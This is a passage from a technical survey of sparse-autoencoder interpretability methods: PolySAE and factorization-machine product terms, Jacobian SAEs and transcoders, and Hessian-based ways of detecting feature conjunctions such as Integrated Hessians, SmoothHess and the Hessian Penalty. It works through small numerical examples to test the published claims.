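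These results concern the linear part of the dictionary. The steering vector dᵢ + dⱼ contains no pair vector or product, so the experiment does not test whether the directions added by the product terms affect the model. If anything, the successes suggest that a sum can be enough, because the model's later layers can combine "Canada" and "oil". A direct test would add the pair vector bᵢⱼ and compare the result with adding dᵢ + dⱼ alone. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* similarly criticises work on polynomial SAEs for describing representations and reconstructions but not how latents combine in the model's behaviour.

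Some of the comparisons are also less clear than the scores suggest. For the prompt "The controversial cross-border pipeline project is called the", PolySAE's directions produced "Keystone XL" and the SAE's produced "Trans Mountain pipeline". Trans Mountain is another disputed Canadian oil pipeline, so the SAE's directions had also combined Canada and oil. For document × contents, where the target was "chapters", PolySAE's directions produced a sentence about the Department of Homeland Security, and the paper lists this as a meaningful change. The 27 concepts came from PolySAE's list of interactions, so the selection favoured PolySAE.

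### Why pair terms do not bind

When the latents for Alice, Bob, Paris and London are all equally active, their products are the same regardless of who lives in which city, so PolySAE's pair and triple terms cannot distinguish Alice living in Paris and Bob in London from the reverse. Differences in the latents' strengths could distinguish the two situations. Suppose Alice and her city both had a value of 2, while Bob and his city both had a value of 1. Alice × Paris would then be 4 if Alice lived in Paris and 2 if she lived in London. But the Paris latent itself would be 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, so an ordinary SAE would also preserve the difference. Multiplication could enlarge such a difference or give it its own direction, but only if the encoder had already captured it in the latents.

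The encoder could also record the pairing with different latents, each detecting a single binding, such as Alice in the role "resident of Paris". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) shows how to construct these latents when an activation contains a tensor product representation. Unbinding is linear, so the strength of a binding is a linear function of the activation, and an ordinary latent of the form ReLU(d·h + c) can detect it. In the two-by-two matrices for the two residents, for example, such a latent would read the Alice–Paris cell, which is 1 in one situation and 0 in the other.

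This solution uses a standard SAE without product terms. It also requires a latent for each combination of filler and role, and PolySAE was meant to avoid adding so many compound entries. With separate latents for Alice and Paris, PolySAE avoids the extra entries but loses the pairing.

The pair terms don't encode roles either. PolySAE uses the same matrix U for both factors, so Alice × Bob is identical to Bob × Alice, as in a bilinear layer. Koromilas and colleagues call some of their examples "morphological binding", as when "administration" and "-ers" combine in "Administrators". These are conjunctions, because each example has only one stem and one suffix, which can't be paired wrongly.

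### Claflin's identity and integration features

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) claims that networks store two kinds of information in the same activations. "Feature identity" is which concepts are present, and "feature integration" is how they combine. For example, "surprise" with "birthday" suggests joy, while "surprise" with "diagnosis" suggests anxiety. On this view, a latent that responds to several unrelated concepts may encode a relation between them rather than being a side effect of crowding.

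To capture integration, Claflin added a neural factorization machine to an SAE. He and Chua (2017), in *Neural Factorization Machines for Sparse Predictive Analytics*, designed this model for tasks such as recommending products, where combinations like occupation and gender matter. Each latent i has a learned vector vᵢ, and the model computes

½[(Σᵢ zᵢvᵢ)² − Σᵢ (zᵢvᵢ)²],

squaring each entry separately. Subtracting the individual squares leaves only products of different latents. With the weights from the star and coffee example, 0.6 and 0.8, the result is ½(1.96 − 1.00) = 0.48, which is 0.6 × 0.8, and it is 0 if either latent is off. PolySAE's squares do not have this property. Claflin's printed formula halves only the first term, which would give −0.02 here and leave some of the squares in, though this may be a misprint. A small network with a ReLU then processes the products, so the final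 output mixes interactions of many orders.

Claflin trained the system on activations from the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, using 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text and 50,000 latents. In the sequential version, Claflin trained the SAE first and then trained the factorization machine to predict the SAE's error. In the joint version, all the parts were trained together. Both versions also had a "linear integration" part, which adds a learned vector for each latent, scaled by the latent's value.

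The joint version's reconstruction error was 0.162, about 41 per cent lower than the 0.275 of an SAE. But Claflin reports an even lower error, 0.136, for the SAE trained in the first stage. Unless the two SAE errors were measured differently, the improvement depends on a weak baseline. The sequential version cut the error from 0.367 to 0.281, but its baseline was an SAE limited to its 250 largest latents per token, so the correction may mostly have restored what that limit removed.

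Claflin also measured how much the model's predictions changed when a reconstruction replaced the original activation. The table shows how much each part reduced that change.

| Test | Linear part alone | Product part alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, change in predictions | 29.8% | 0.9% | 29.8% |
| Joint, change in predictions | 50.9% | 8.6% | 51.9% |
| Joint, loss on real text | 25.7% | 4.2% | 26.2% |

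Claflin emphasises that the product part alone achieves about a sixth of the joint system's improvement with only 3 per cent of its parameters. But the product part adds at most one percentage point when the linear part is already present. Claflin acknowledges that the two parts overlap and says this may mean most feature computation is low-order.

The linear part cannot represent interactions. The model's activations have 3,200 entries, according to its configuration file on Hugging Face, so one vector for each of 50,000 latents takes 160 million parameters. That is 32 per cent of Claflin's 496 million, the share the paper gives for its integration components. The linear part is therefore as large as a second complete decoder. If it reads the same latents as the first decoder, as the formulas indicate, the two add up to a single linear decoder, which an ordinary SAE could have learned. In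 that case, the linear part's large benefit must come from some difference in training.

The same problem affects Claflin's evidence that latents divide into two types. In the joint version, some latents had short directions in the main decoder and others had longer ones. The length of a latent's direction had a correlation of −0.987 with the share of its total weight in the integration parts. But a latent with little weight in the main decoder will tend to have a larger share in the integration parts anyway, because the shares add up to one.

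The only direct test of an interaction used sentences that varied in formality (formal or casual) and emotion (emotional or neutral). Claflin trained a second SAE on the factorization machine's internal values, selected one of its 7,500 latents because it responded strongly to these differences, and set it to various levels. The effect on words such as "profoundly" and "totally" depended on formality and emotion jointly (p = 0.027). A comparison latent had no such effect. A result at that level from one selected latent justifies repeating the experiment on many more, but it doesn't prove that there is a second code. The passages that most activated latents of this kind centred on tokens such as "that" and a closing bracket, and Claflin could not work out what the latents meant.

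## Sparse Jacobians between feature dictionaries

PolySAE and Claflin's system combine latents that describe a single activation. Studying what a layer computes also requires knowing how the latents before the layer affect the latents after it. One way to measure this is the Jacobian, a table with a row for each output latent and a column for each input latent. Each entry is the change in the output latent per unit of change in the input latent, for small changes.

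### Why sparse latents can have dense connections

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, and each has 32 active latents on a token. The Jacobian between the active latents then has 1,024 entries, one for each pair of an input and an output latent. Ordinary SAE training does nothing to keep these entries small, so every active output latent may depend on all 32 active input latents.

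The choice of dictionary alone can cause this. Take a layer that copies a two-number activation unchanged, and an input SAE with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The output SAE could use the same two directions or a rotated pair, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). For the activation (2, 1), either choice gives an exact reconstruction with two active latents:

| Output directions | Output latents | Jacobian, first row | Jacobian, second row | Sum of absolute values |
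|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as input | 2 and 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Rotated | 2.12 and 0.71 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) | 2.83 |

Both dictionaries have the same reconstruction error and the same number of active latents, but only the first shows that the layer copies each feature separately.

An MLP's nonlinearity acts on its hidden units, and *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* points out that these units need not correspond sparsely to SAE latents. Separately trained SAEs may also split or absorb the same feature differently on the two sides of a layer, as Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) note in *SCALAR*, so some connections may reflect the SAEs rather than the model.

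Early attempts to simplify the connections did not change the SAEs. Some researchers trained a sparse matrix to predict output latents from input latents, and found that many output latents were close to a weighted sum of a few input latents. But accurate prediction does not show that the inputs cause the output. Others replaced the MLP with its gradient at one token, which worked well near inputs that strongly activated the output latent and poorly elsewhere.

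*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) used Jacobians to choose the directions themselves. It applied a singular value decomposition to the Jacobians between adjacent layers, dropped directions that had no influence on the next layer, and rotated the rest to make their interactions sparser. However, these directions cannot separate features in superposition, and neither can a bilinear layer's eigenvectors.

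### Training two dictionaries together

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train the input and output SAEs at the same time and penalise large slopes between them. Both are Top-k SAEs. The path from the input latents z to the output latents has three steps:

1. The input SAE's decoder turns the latents into an activation, x̂ = Dz + c.
2. The MLP turns x̂ into an output, Pφ(Wx̂), where φ is its nonlinearity.
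3. The output SAE's encoder E computes a score for each output latent and keeps the k largest.

The Jacobian entry Jᵢⱼ is the slope of output latent i with respect to input latent j along this path. If y is the MLP's output, the training loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|.

The first two terms are the SAEs' reconstruction errors. The third is an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the slopes. In the copying example, this penalty would favour the first dictionary, whose slopes sum to 2. With λ = 0, minimising the loss gives two ordinary SAEs.

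With 32,000 latents on each side and 1,000 tokens in a training batch, the full Jacobian has about a trillion entries. But only k input latents and k output latents are active on each token. Farnik and colleagues make every slope involving an inactive latent zero by applying the Top-k rule again at the start of the path, which leaves the latents unchanged. With k = 32, only 1,024 entries per token remain, about a millionth of the full Jacobian.

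Computing even these entries with standard software would take k backward passes through the layer. Farnik and colleagues instead derived a formula by hand from the chain rule:

J = (E_active P) diag(φ′) (W D_active)

E_active contains the encoder rows for the active output latents, D_active contains the decoder columns for the active input latents, and φ′ contains the slope of the nonlinearity at each hidden unit. The formula needs only three matrix multiplications. On Pythia-70M, training a pair of SAEs with the Jacobian penalty took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for a single ordinary SAE. Training two ordinary SAEs one after the other would take 66 minutes, so the penalty adds only about 6 minutes.

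In the first design, the output SAE learned from the MLP's response to the input SAE's reconstruction, so its training data changed whenever the input SAE did and were meaningless early in training. Farnik and colleagues fixed this by training the output SAE on the MLP's real output.

### How a Jacobian SAE differs from a transcoder

Transcoders also produce connections between features, but they replace the MLP. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) trains a wider MLP with few active hidden units to imitate the original. Before a unit's ReLU, each earlier feature contributes its strength on the current input times a fixed weight. A Jacobian SAE keeps the original MLP, so its connections are slopes that can change from token to token.

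A transcoder's fixed weights are easier to generalise from, but they describe an approximation of the MLP, whose errors may hide part of the original computation. Farnik and colleagues argue that the two methods also give different information. A transcoder latent shows that the MLP does some computation related to a concept, while a Jacobian SAE shows which input features an output feature depends on. They did not compare the methods quantitatively because they saw no meaningful way to do so.

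### Results on Pythia

Farnik and colleagues tested Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and the penalty greatly reduced the number of large slopes in all three. In layer 15 of Pythia-410M, the median pair of latents had an average absolute slope of about 0.0007, while one of the strongest pairs reached 0.4.

An L1 penalty could produce such numbers just by shrinking every entry of the Jacobian. To check, Farnik and colleagues compared several norms of the Jacobian, some of which depend mostly on the largest entries. Uniform shrinking would reduce all the norms at about the same rate. Instead, the norms that count every entry fell much more than those that depend mostly on the largest, so the Jacobian shrank slightly but mainly became sparser.

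The best penalty strength was about 0.5 for Pythia-410M and 1 for Pythia-70M. At these values, the models predicted text only slightly worse from these SAEs' reconstructions than from those of ordinary SAEs. Stronger penalties damaged reconstruction, almost entirely in the output SAE. Farnik and colleagues do not explain why the two SAEs differed. One possible reason is that training fixes the length of each decoder vector, so the input SAE cannot lower the penalty by shrinking its decoder, but the output SAE can lower it by shrinking its encoder.

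In tests scored by a language model, the latents were about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs. Because latents from random networks can also score well on such tests, Farnik and colleagues compared the Jacobians of trained models with those of copies with randomly reset weights. The trained models had sparser Jacobians even with ordinary SAEs, and the penalty increased the difference.

This suggests that the method finds structure the model learned. However, the comparison counts slopes above fixed thresholds, so differences in overall scale may explain part of the gap.

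Individual connections were harder to interpret. For one of the strongest pairs in Pythia-410M, both latents respond to the start of a negative contraction, such as "didn" before "'t", so the MLP may just be passing this feature along. Farnik and colleagues expected a pair's slope to rise and fall with the activations of its two latents, but in a small sample from Pythia-70M, most correlations were only about 0.1. They describe interpreting the pairs as "very subtle and complex" and leave it to future work.

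### From small changes to large ones

A slope describes only the effect of small changes, so removing an input latent could still affect an output latent even if the slope between them is zero. Farnik and colleagues tested this by varying one input latent at a time. For 88 per cent of the pairs they examined, plotting the output latent against the input latent gave a straight line. Another 10 per cent gave a line with a jump where the output latent switched on or off, and the remaining 2 per cent fit neither pattern.

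They also subtracted 1 from an input latent, a large change given that the median value was 2.5. In 97.7 per cent of 10 million pairs, the output latent changed by almost exactly the amount predicted from the slope. Much of this agreement must come from pairs with almost no connection, where no change is predicted and none occurs. In Pythia-70M, most of the exceptions had a slope near zero but a large change, because the output latent fell out of the top k. Such cases were only 2.1 per cent of pairs, but each token has 32 active output latents, so about two output latents switched off for every three changes to an input.

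The test also covered only output latents that were already active. Suppose the output SAE keeps the two largest of the scores 5, 3 and 2.9. If removing an input latent raises the third score by 0.2 and doesn't change the others, the third latent goes from 0 to 3.1 and the second from 3 to 0, but a Jacobian over the active latents predicts no change.

Such switches are common. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, removed one latent at a time in five public pairs of ordinary Top-k SAEs, each pair spanning a whole transformer block. Removing a latent changed which latents were active in the next SAE 74 to 89 per cent of the time. In those cases, the latents that switched on or off accounted for most of the change.

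On one pair of Top-k SAEs for Pythia-70M, predictions from slopes alone had a median error of 74 per cent of the true change. Adding the predicted change to every score and selecting the top k again cut the error to 12 per cent. The Top-k rule causes most of the error. With a pair of ReLU SAEs, whose latents rise continuously from zero, the error was below 8 per cent even without the correction.

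However, the correction made predictions of the model's behaviour worse. When Li put the predicted latents back into the model on a grammar task, the average error in predicting how much its preference for the correct verb changed was 0.285 with the correction and 0.146 without it. The switches implied a larger change in the activation than occurred, and a change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancelled the excess. Some of the jumps that the Jacobian misses therefore come from the SAE rather than the model.

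### An independent test on a toy model

Fillingham and colleagues tested whether sparser Jacobians give simpler circuits. They trained a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters on Shakespeare, ranked the connections between each pair of SAEs and kept only the strongest. Their score measures how far the model's predictions move from the original as they remove more connections, so a lower score is better. For the Jacobian SAEs, they took the best of 12 penalty strengths in each layer. The table gives the scores in thousands.

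| Layer | Ordinary Top-k SAEs | Jacobian SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 55.5 | 41.9 |
| 3 | 156.9 | 141.6 |
| 4 | 134.7 | 153.6 |
| Total | 348.1 | 344.0 |

Jacobian SAEs did better in the two middle layers and worse in the first and last. Fillingham and colleagues report an overall improvement of 8.5 per cent, but the layer scores they list add up to an improvement of about 1 per cent.

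Part of the reason is that the score also counts poor reconstruction. A second version of the score compares the pruned connections with the complete pair of SAEs instead of the original model. On this version, the strongest penalty lowered the third layer's score by 91 per cent. The penalty can therefore concentrate the computation in fewer connections, but worse reconstruction can cancel the benefit. In the last layer, none of the penalties improved either version of the score.

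### Gated layers and several layers

Farnik and colleagues' formula applies to the older, GPT-2-style MLPs in Pythia. They expected it to be fairly easy to extend to the gated layers of newer models, and the algebra supports this. If a hidden unit computes (w·x)σ(v·x), its slope along a feature direction d is

σ(v·x)(w·d) + (w·x)σ′(v·x)(v·d).

The first term is the feature's effect on the unit's linear factor, and the second is its effect through the gate. The Jacobian formula therefore gains one more term of the same kind.

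Some methods ignore part of the activation function's slope. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) treats Swish as linear by holding its sigmoid factor fixed. It finds that circuits built from an MLP's hidden units are about 100 times smaller than circuits built from its output entries, which closes much of the gap with SAEs. So simple circuits may not always require a learned dictionary.

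Going beyond a single MLP is harder. Fillingham and colleagues extended the formula to include the skip connection, which adds the MLP's input to its output, but had to replace the model's normalisation with a function that acts on each entry separately. Attention is a bigger obstacle because every token can affect later ones. For GPT-2 small, storing the full Jacobian of an attention layer would take about 2.25 terabytes.

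Their alternative, the Staircase SAE, lets each layer reuse the dictionaries of earlier layers. Across transformer blocks, it scored 63 per cent better than ordinary SAEs relative to the number of possible connections, but 29 per cent worse in absolute terms.

Chaining the Jacobians of successive layers also causes errors. When Li predicted the change in a middle SAE's latents and passed it through the next block, the error at the third layer was at least 88 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for a single derivative through both blocks without the middle SAE.

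The LessWrong post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* instead uses transcoders that span several layers and have few connections. The latents and connections were often interpretable, but feature splitting sometimes hid the direction the model used in its computation.

### Dependence is not joint action

A Jacobian shows which inputs an output depends on, but not whether those inputs interact. Suppose one output latent computes star + coffee and another computes star × coffee. The table gives each output's slopes, first for star and then for coffee.

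| Output | Star = 1, coffee = 1 | Star = 1, coffee = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Star + coffee | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Star × coffee | 1 and 1 | 2 and 1 |

When both inputs are 1, the sum and the product have the same Jacobian. The straight-line test does not distinguish them either, because it varies one latent while holding the others fixed.

The penalty could even hide a conjunction inside an input latent. If the input SAE replaces the star and coffee latents with a single latent for both together, the product's slopes in the first case fall from a total of 2 to about 1.4, and the Jacobian becomes sparser. By contrast, the interaction penalties researchers have tried with crosscoders target joint effects directly.

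In a bilinear layer, the slope of output c with respect to input i, before the output SAE selects its active features, is 2Σⱼ t̃_cᵢⱼzⱼ. This sum combines the layer's fixed weights for all the active partners of i into one number, so a single Jacobian cannot show which partner matters.

Farnik and colleagues' statistics suggest that other features affect the slopes. Across the three Pythia models, the median standard deviation of a pair's slope from token to token was between 25 and 38 per cent of the median slope's size. Since most output latents respond linearly to a single input, changes in that input's own strength probably explain little of this variation. Identifying which other features are responsible requires second derivatives, which measure how each slope changes as a second input changes.

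## Hessians and the detection of conjunctions

The Hessian of an output f is the matrix of its second derivatives. Its entry for latents a and b, the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂a∂b, is the rate at which the slope of f with respect to a changes as b increases. If f is smooth and this entry is zero everywhere, f is the sum of a function of a and a function of b (with the other latents fixed), so the two latents have no joint effect.

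### Mixed derivatives and mixed differences

A researcher can also measure a joint effect without calculus, by running the network four times with each latent on or off:

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

This mixed difference is a's effect when b is present minus a's effect when b is absent. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020), which introduced the interaction detector Archipelago, gets the same expression by replacing both derivatives in ∂²f/∂a∂b with finite steps. For a smooth function, the mixed difference equals the integral of the mixed derivative over the square between (0, 0) and (1, 1).

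| Output | f(0, 0) | f(1, 0) | f(0, 1) | f(1, 1) | Mixed difference | Mixed derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| a × b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(a + b − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, except on the line a + b = 1 |

The last two outputs agree on all four inputs, and both are conjunctions. But the graph of ReLU(a + b − 1) is two flat pieces that meet along the line a + b = 1. Its slope in a changes only at that line, so the mixed derivative is zero on both sides of the line and undefined on it.

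The mixed difference depends on the starting values. If each latent goes from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) gives 3 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 0. The sign also matters, because an output that is 1 when at least one latent is present gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Here the negative value means that either latent is enough, not that the output needs both.

A ReLU network of any depth is piecewise linear, so its Hessian is zero at almost every input. This is a problem for a standard definition of interaction, which the survey *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) takes from Friedman and Popescu's *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008). Under this definition, two features interact if the square of the model's mixed derivative with respect to them, averaged over the data, is above zero. The survey describes methods of this kind as exact,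 up to the performance of the model, but they would find no interactions in a ReLU network.

### Why a bilinear layer's Hessian is constant

For one output direction of a bilinear layer, the slope for feature i is 2Σⱼ t̃ᵢⱼzⱼ, where t̃ᵢⱼ is the interaction matrix in the feature basis and zⱼ is the strength of feature j. Differentiating again with respect to zⱼ gives 2t̃ᵢⱼ, so the Hessian is twice the interaction matrix on every input. Biases don't change the Hessian, because they add only constant and linear terms.

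The weights also give the mixed difference exactly. Increasing feature i by α and feature j by β produces a mixed difference of 2αβt̃ᵢⱼ, however large the increases are and whatever other features are active. If the weight between star and coffee is 0.5, the mixed difference is 1 when both increase by 1, and 6 when star increases by 2 and coffee by 3. The interaction matrices that Pearce and colleagues compute therefore already contain every conjunction in the layer.

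This covers only the layer. The output SAE then applies a threshold, which can create further conjunctions. If the layer computes a + b and the encoder subtracts 1 before its ReLU, the output latent is ReLU(a + b − 1), although the layer has no interaction between a and b.

In other layers, the Hessian changes with the input. A gated unit (w·x)ReLU(v·x) has the Hessian of a bilinear unit while its gate is open and a Hessian of zero while it is closed. In an ordinary MLP with a smooth nonlinearity φ, the entry for input latents i and j is

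Σₐ qₐ φ″(wₐ·x)(wₐ·dᵢ)(wₐ·dⱼ).

Here qₐ is the weight of hidden unit a on the output, wₐ is the unit's row of W, dᵢ and dⱼ are the decoder directions, and φ″ is the second derivative of φ. The Pythia models use GELU, a smooth function for which φ″ is about 0.8 at zero, −0.1 at 2 and −0.03 at 3. A hidden unit therefore contributes much less to the Hessian when its input is far from zero, so the Hessian at one token can miss a conjunction even in a smooth network.

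### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, solve this by collecting second derivatives along a path. They start from Integrated Gradients, which compares an input with a baseline such as all zeros. For each feature, it averages the slope of the output with respect to that feature along the straight line from baseline to input, then multiplies the average by the change in the feature. The scores add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline.

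Integrated Hessians applies the same procedure to the scores, to find how much feature j contributes to the score of feature i. With a baseline of zero and two different features, the result is

Γᵢⱼ = xᵢxⱼ ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f(αβx)/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ.

For ReLU networks, Janizek and colleagues first replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation, which requires no retraining. At the input (1, 1), the interaction score for a and b is 0 for a + b and 0.25 for a × b. For ReLU(a + b − 1), it approaches 0.17 as SoftPlus approaches ReLU. The path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) crosses the ReLU's bend at a + b = 1, so the method detects a conjunction that the Hessian at (1, 1) misses.

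These scores are harder to interpret than a mixed difference. For a × b with an output of 1, the method assigns 0.25 to a with b, 0.25 to b with a, and 0.25 to each latent by itself, even though neither latent has any effect alone.

Janizek and colleagues tested Integrated Hessians on artificial data with ten features and 20 interacting pairs. They removed the interactions that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how quickly its error rose. In the main test, error rose faster with Integrated Hessians than with every other method except an approximate version of the Shapley Interaction Index, which comes from game theory. That index would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours on 1,000 examples with 500 features each.

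They also compared two classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer, correctly classified the sentence as positive, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler network classified it as negative, and most of its learned interactions were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". The features here are word tokens, so finding this conjunction did not require an SAE. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) extends the approach to three or more features by applying the procedure again.

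### SmoothHess

*SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) smooths the network's output instead of its individual neurons. It replaces f(x) with its average over inputs x + δ, where δ is Gaussian noise, and takes the Hessian of that average. The averaging has to come first because a ReLU network's Hessian is zero at almost every input, so averaging the Hessians would give zero. Averaging the outputs smooths the bends between linear regions, so the Hessian can be nonzero.

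A version of Stein's lemma makes the calculation practical, because it needs only the network's gradients:

Hessian of the smoothed network = average of δ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ / σ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each direction. The formula measures whether noise in one feature correlates with the slope for another. In ReLU(a + b − 1), the slope for b is 1 when a + b > 1 and 0 when a + b < 1. Samples with a larger a are more likely to have a + b > 1, so the noise in a correlates with the slope for b.

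The answer depends on σ. For ReLU(a + b − 1), the smoothed mixed derivative is:

| Noise (σ) | At (0.5, 0.5), on the bend | At (1, 1), away from the bend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.82 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

For a × b, the mixed second derivative with respect to a and b is 1 everywhere. With too little noise, SmoothHess misses a conjunction whose bend is some distance from the input, so a researcher has to decide in advance how large a change in the input should count.

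Torop and colleagues tested how well the estimated slopes and second derivatives predict an image classifier's response to small changes in its input. SmoothHess had the lowest error in all 18 combinations of dataset, output and size of change. For the class scores on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, its squared error for the smallest changes was 0.00098, compared with 0.0021 for SoftPlus and 0.013 for a smoothed gradient without second derivatives. The pixels' joint effects therefore account for most of the gradient's error.

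Second derivatives helped less in designing adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input meant to cause misclassification. On MNIST, medium-sized attacks that used second derivatives lowered the classifier's accuracy to 48.0 per cent, compared with 48.8 per cent for attacks that used the smoothed gradient alone.

Both methods score every pair of features, so the number of scores grows with the square of the number of features. For ImageNet photographs, Torop and colleagues calculate about 10 billion entries and suggest estimating only the most important eigenvectors. An SAE with 32,000 latents has about 512 million distinct pairs for each output latent. If 32 latents are active on a token, only 496 of those pairs matter for that token, so sparse latents suit these methods better than pixels do. But the published tests use pixels, words and similar inputs. *H-Sets* (2026), a newer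 Hessian-guided method, also works on image classifiers.

### Why varying one latent at a time is not enough

Farnik and colleagues described the map between their input and output latents as mostly linear, because most input-output pairs gave a straight line when they varied only the input latent. This does not rule out conjunctions, because the product a × b also gives a straight line when either variable changes and the other is held fixed.

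Suppose star has a strength of 2, coffee has a strength of 3 and the output is their product, 6. The slope for star is 3, so removing star should lower the output by 3 × 2 = 6, and it does. The slope for coffee is 2, so removing coffee should also lower the output by 6, and it does. A pure conjunction therefore passes both the straight-line test and Farnik and colleagues' check on larger changes. It shows up only when both latents are removed together, because the output then falls by 6 rather than by 12, the sum of the two separate drops.

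Farnik and colleagues report in an appendix that second derivatives are effectively zero for the vast majority of latent pairs, each made up of an input latent a and an output latent f. They estimated these derivatives by changing a in steps of 0.005 with all the other input latents fixed, so they measured ∂²f/∂a², a diagonal entry of the Hessian, and no mixed derivatives. These measurements would miss a product f = a × b, for which both diagonal entries are zero and the mixed derivative is 1.

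The diagonal entries carry some information about an ordinary MLP. In the formula above, a hidden unit that contributes to the diagonal entries for both a and b also contributes to their mixed derivative. If qₐφ″ had the same sign for every unit, the mixed derivative could not exceed the larger of the two diagonal entries in magnitude. When the signs differ, the units' contributions can cancel on the diagonal and still produce a mixed derivative, as in a × b, which can be written as a difference of two squares.

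The near-zero second derivatives could therefore mean either that the hidden units were mostly far from their bends or that their effects cancelled. In the first case there would be few conjunctions, but in the second there could be many.

*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) removed two latents for French, separately and together. In some layers, removing both raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of the separate increases, while for Spanish and Japanese the effects roughly added up. The French result looks more like redundancy than synergy, the paper's term for it. If the model needed both latents at once, removing either one would cause most of the increase in loss, and removing both would raise the loss by less than the sum.

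*Structure is not mechanism* (2026) found a similar pattern in DNABERT-2, a model of DNA sequences. Two rows of weights in a gated layer had weak effects separately but a strong effect together. When such rows were suppressed at half strength, a model that summed a fitted effect for each row explained 52 per cent of the variance in new tests. Adding pairwise terms raised this to 89 per cent.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* reports the broadest joint test, which covered six tasks on each of three language models. The test removed random combinations of each prompt's 16 most active latents and measured the effect on the model's answer. The latents' separate effects explained most of the variation in many cases, including about 98 per cent for subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B. Adding a term for each of the 120 pairs of latents raised the average rank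 correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.978 to 0.996.

Joint effects were much larger when the researchers added 16 steering directions to Llama-3.1 8B in different combinations. The directions' separate effects left 64 per cent of the variation unexplained, and adding pairwise terms reduced this to 39 per cent. These experiments measure the combined effect of all the later layers, so they don't show how much a single MLP multiplies its inputs. Each pairwise term is also averaged over different combinations of the other latents, so a joint effect that is positive in some contexts and negative in others can cancel out.

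### What a sparsity penalty on Hessians would require

A Jacobian penalty pushes each output latent to depend on few input latents. A Hessian penalty would instead push towards dictionaries in which few pairs of input latents act jointly, so that researchers could study the remaining conjunctions one by one. No one appears to have published SAEs trained with a penalty on the Hessian between their latents.

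The first obstacle to penalizing the Hessian is its size. A layer with 32,000 latents on each side has about 16 trillion combinations of one output latent and two different input latents. Farnik and colleagues restrict their Jacobian penalty to active latents. Doing the same for the Hessian, with 32 active latents on each side, leaves 32 × 496 = 15,872 combinations per token.

For an ordinary MLP with a smooth nonlinearity, the Hessian formula uses the same two matrix products as their Jacobian formula, with φ″ in place of φ′ and one extra factor for the second latent. In Pythia-70M, these two products take about 67 million multiplications per token, and computing the Hessian entries would add about 33 million. Training would take more computation than that, because the gradient of the penalty involves third derivatives, but it would still be practical for one layer.

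In a ReLU layer, the exact penalty would be zero from the start and would have no effect. Mixed differences could replace it. They would take 529 runs of the layer per token: 1 with all 32 latents, 32 with one latent removed, and 496 with a pair removed, though each run covers every output latent.

Attention layers and stacks of several layers have no such convenient formula. But standard software can multiply a Hessian by a vector without building the Hessian, and multiplying by a vector that selects one latent gives one column. With 32 active latents on each side, this takes 1,024 Hessian-vector products per token.

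*Colour me shocked* (2026) computes Hessians for molecules with fewer Hessian-vector products by recovering several columns at once when their nonzero entries don't overlap. This works because the molecule's structure and the model's distance cut-off show in advance which entries are zero. With SAE latents, nobody knows where the zeros are before training, because the penalty is meant to create them.

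The nearest precedent avoids computing individual entries. Peebles, Peebles and colleagues (2020), in *The Hessian Penalty*, wanted each input of an image generator to control one property of the picture independently of the others. They penalised the squared mixed derivatives, which they estimated from random vectors v whose entries are all +1 or −1. The variance of vᵀHv over such vectors is twice the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of the Hessian H. For a × b, vᵀHv is 2 or −2 with equal probability, so its variance is 4, and the two off-diagonal entries of 1 also give 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. Each value of vᵀHv requires only three runs of the generator:

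vᵀHv ≈ [G(z + εv) − 2G(z) + G(z − εv)] / ε²

Peebles and colleagues usually sampled two vectors and set ε to 0.1. Because the steps are finite, the estimate can also detect bends in a ReLU network. In a generator trained on both sketches and photographs of shoes, the penalty produced a single input that switched between the two. On simple scenes with four varying properties, it left about six of the 12 inputs with almost no effect.

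This estimate is better suited to encouraging independence than sparsity. A Hessian whose only nonzero mixed derivative is 1 has the same sum of squares as one with four mixed derivatives of 0.5, so both receive the same penalty even though the first is sparser. Their sums of absolute values differ (1 and 2), but the variance of vᵀHv does not give that sum, so a true sparsity penalty would still need the individual entries.

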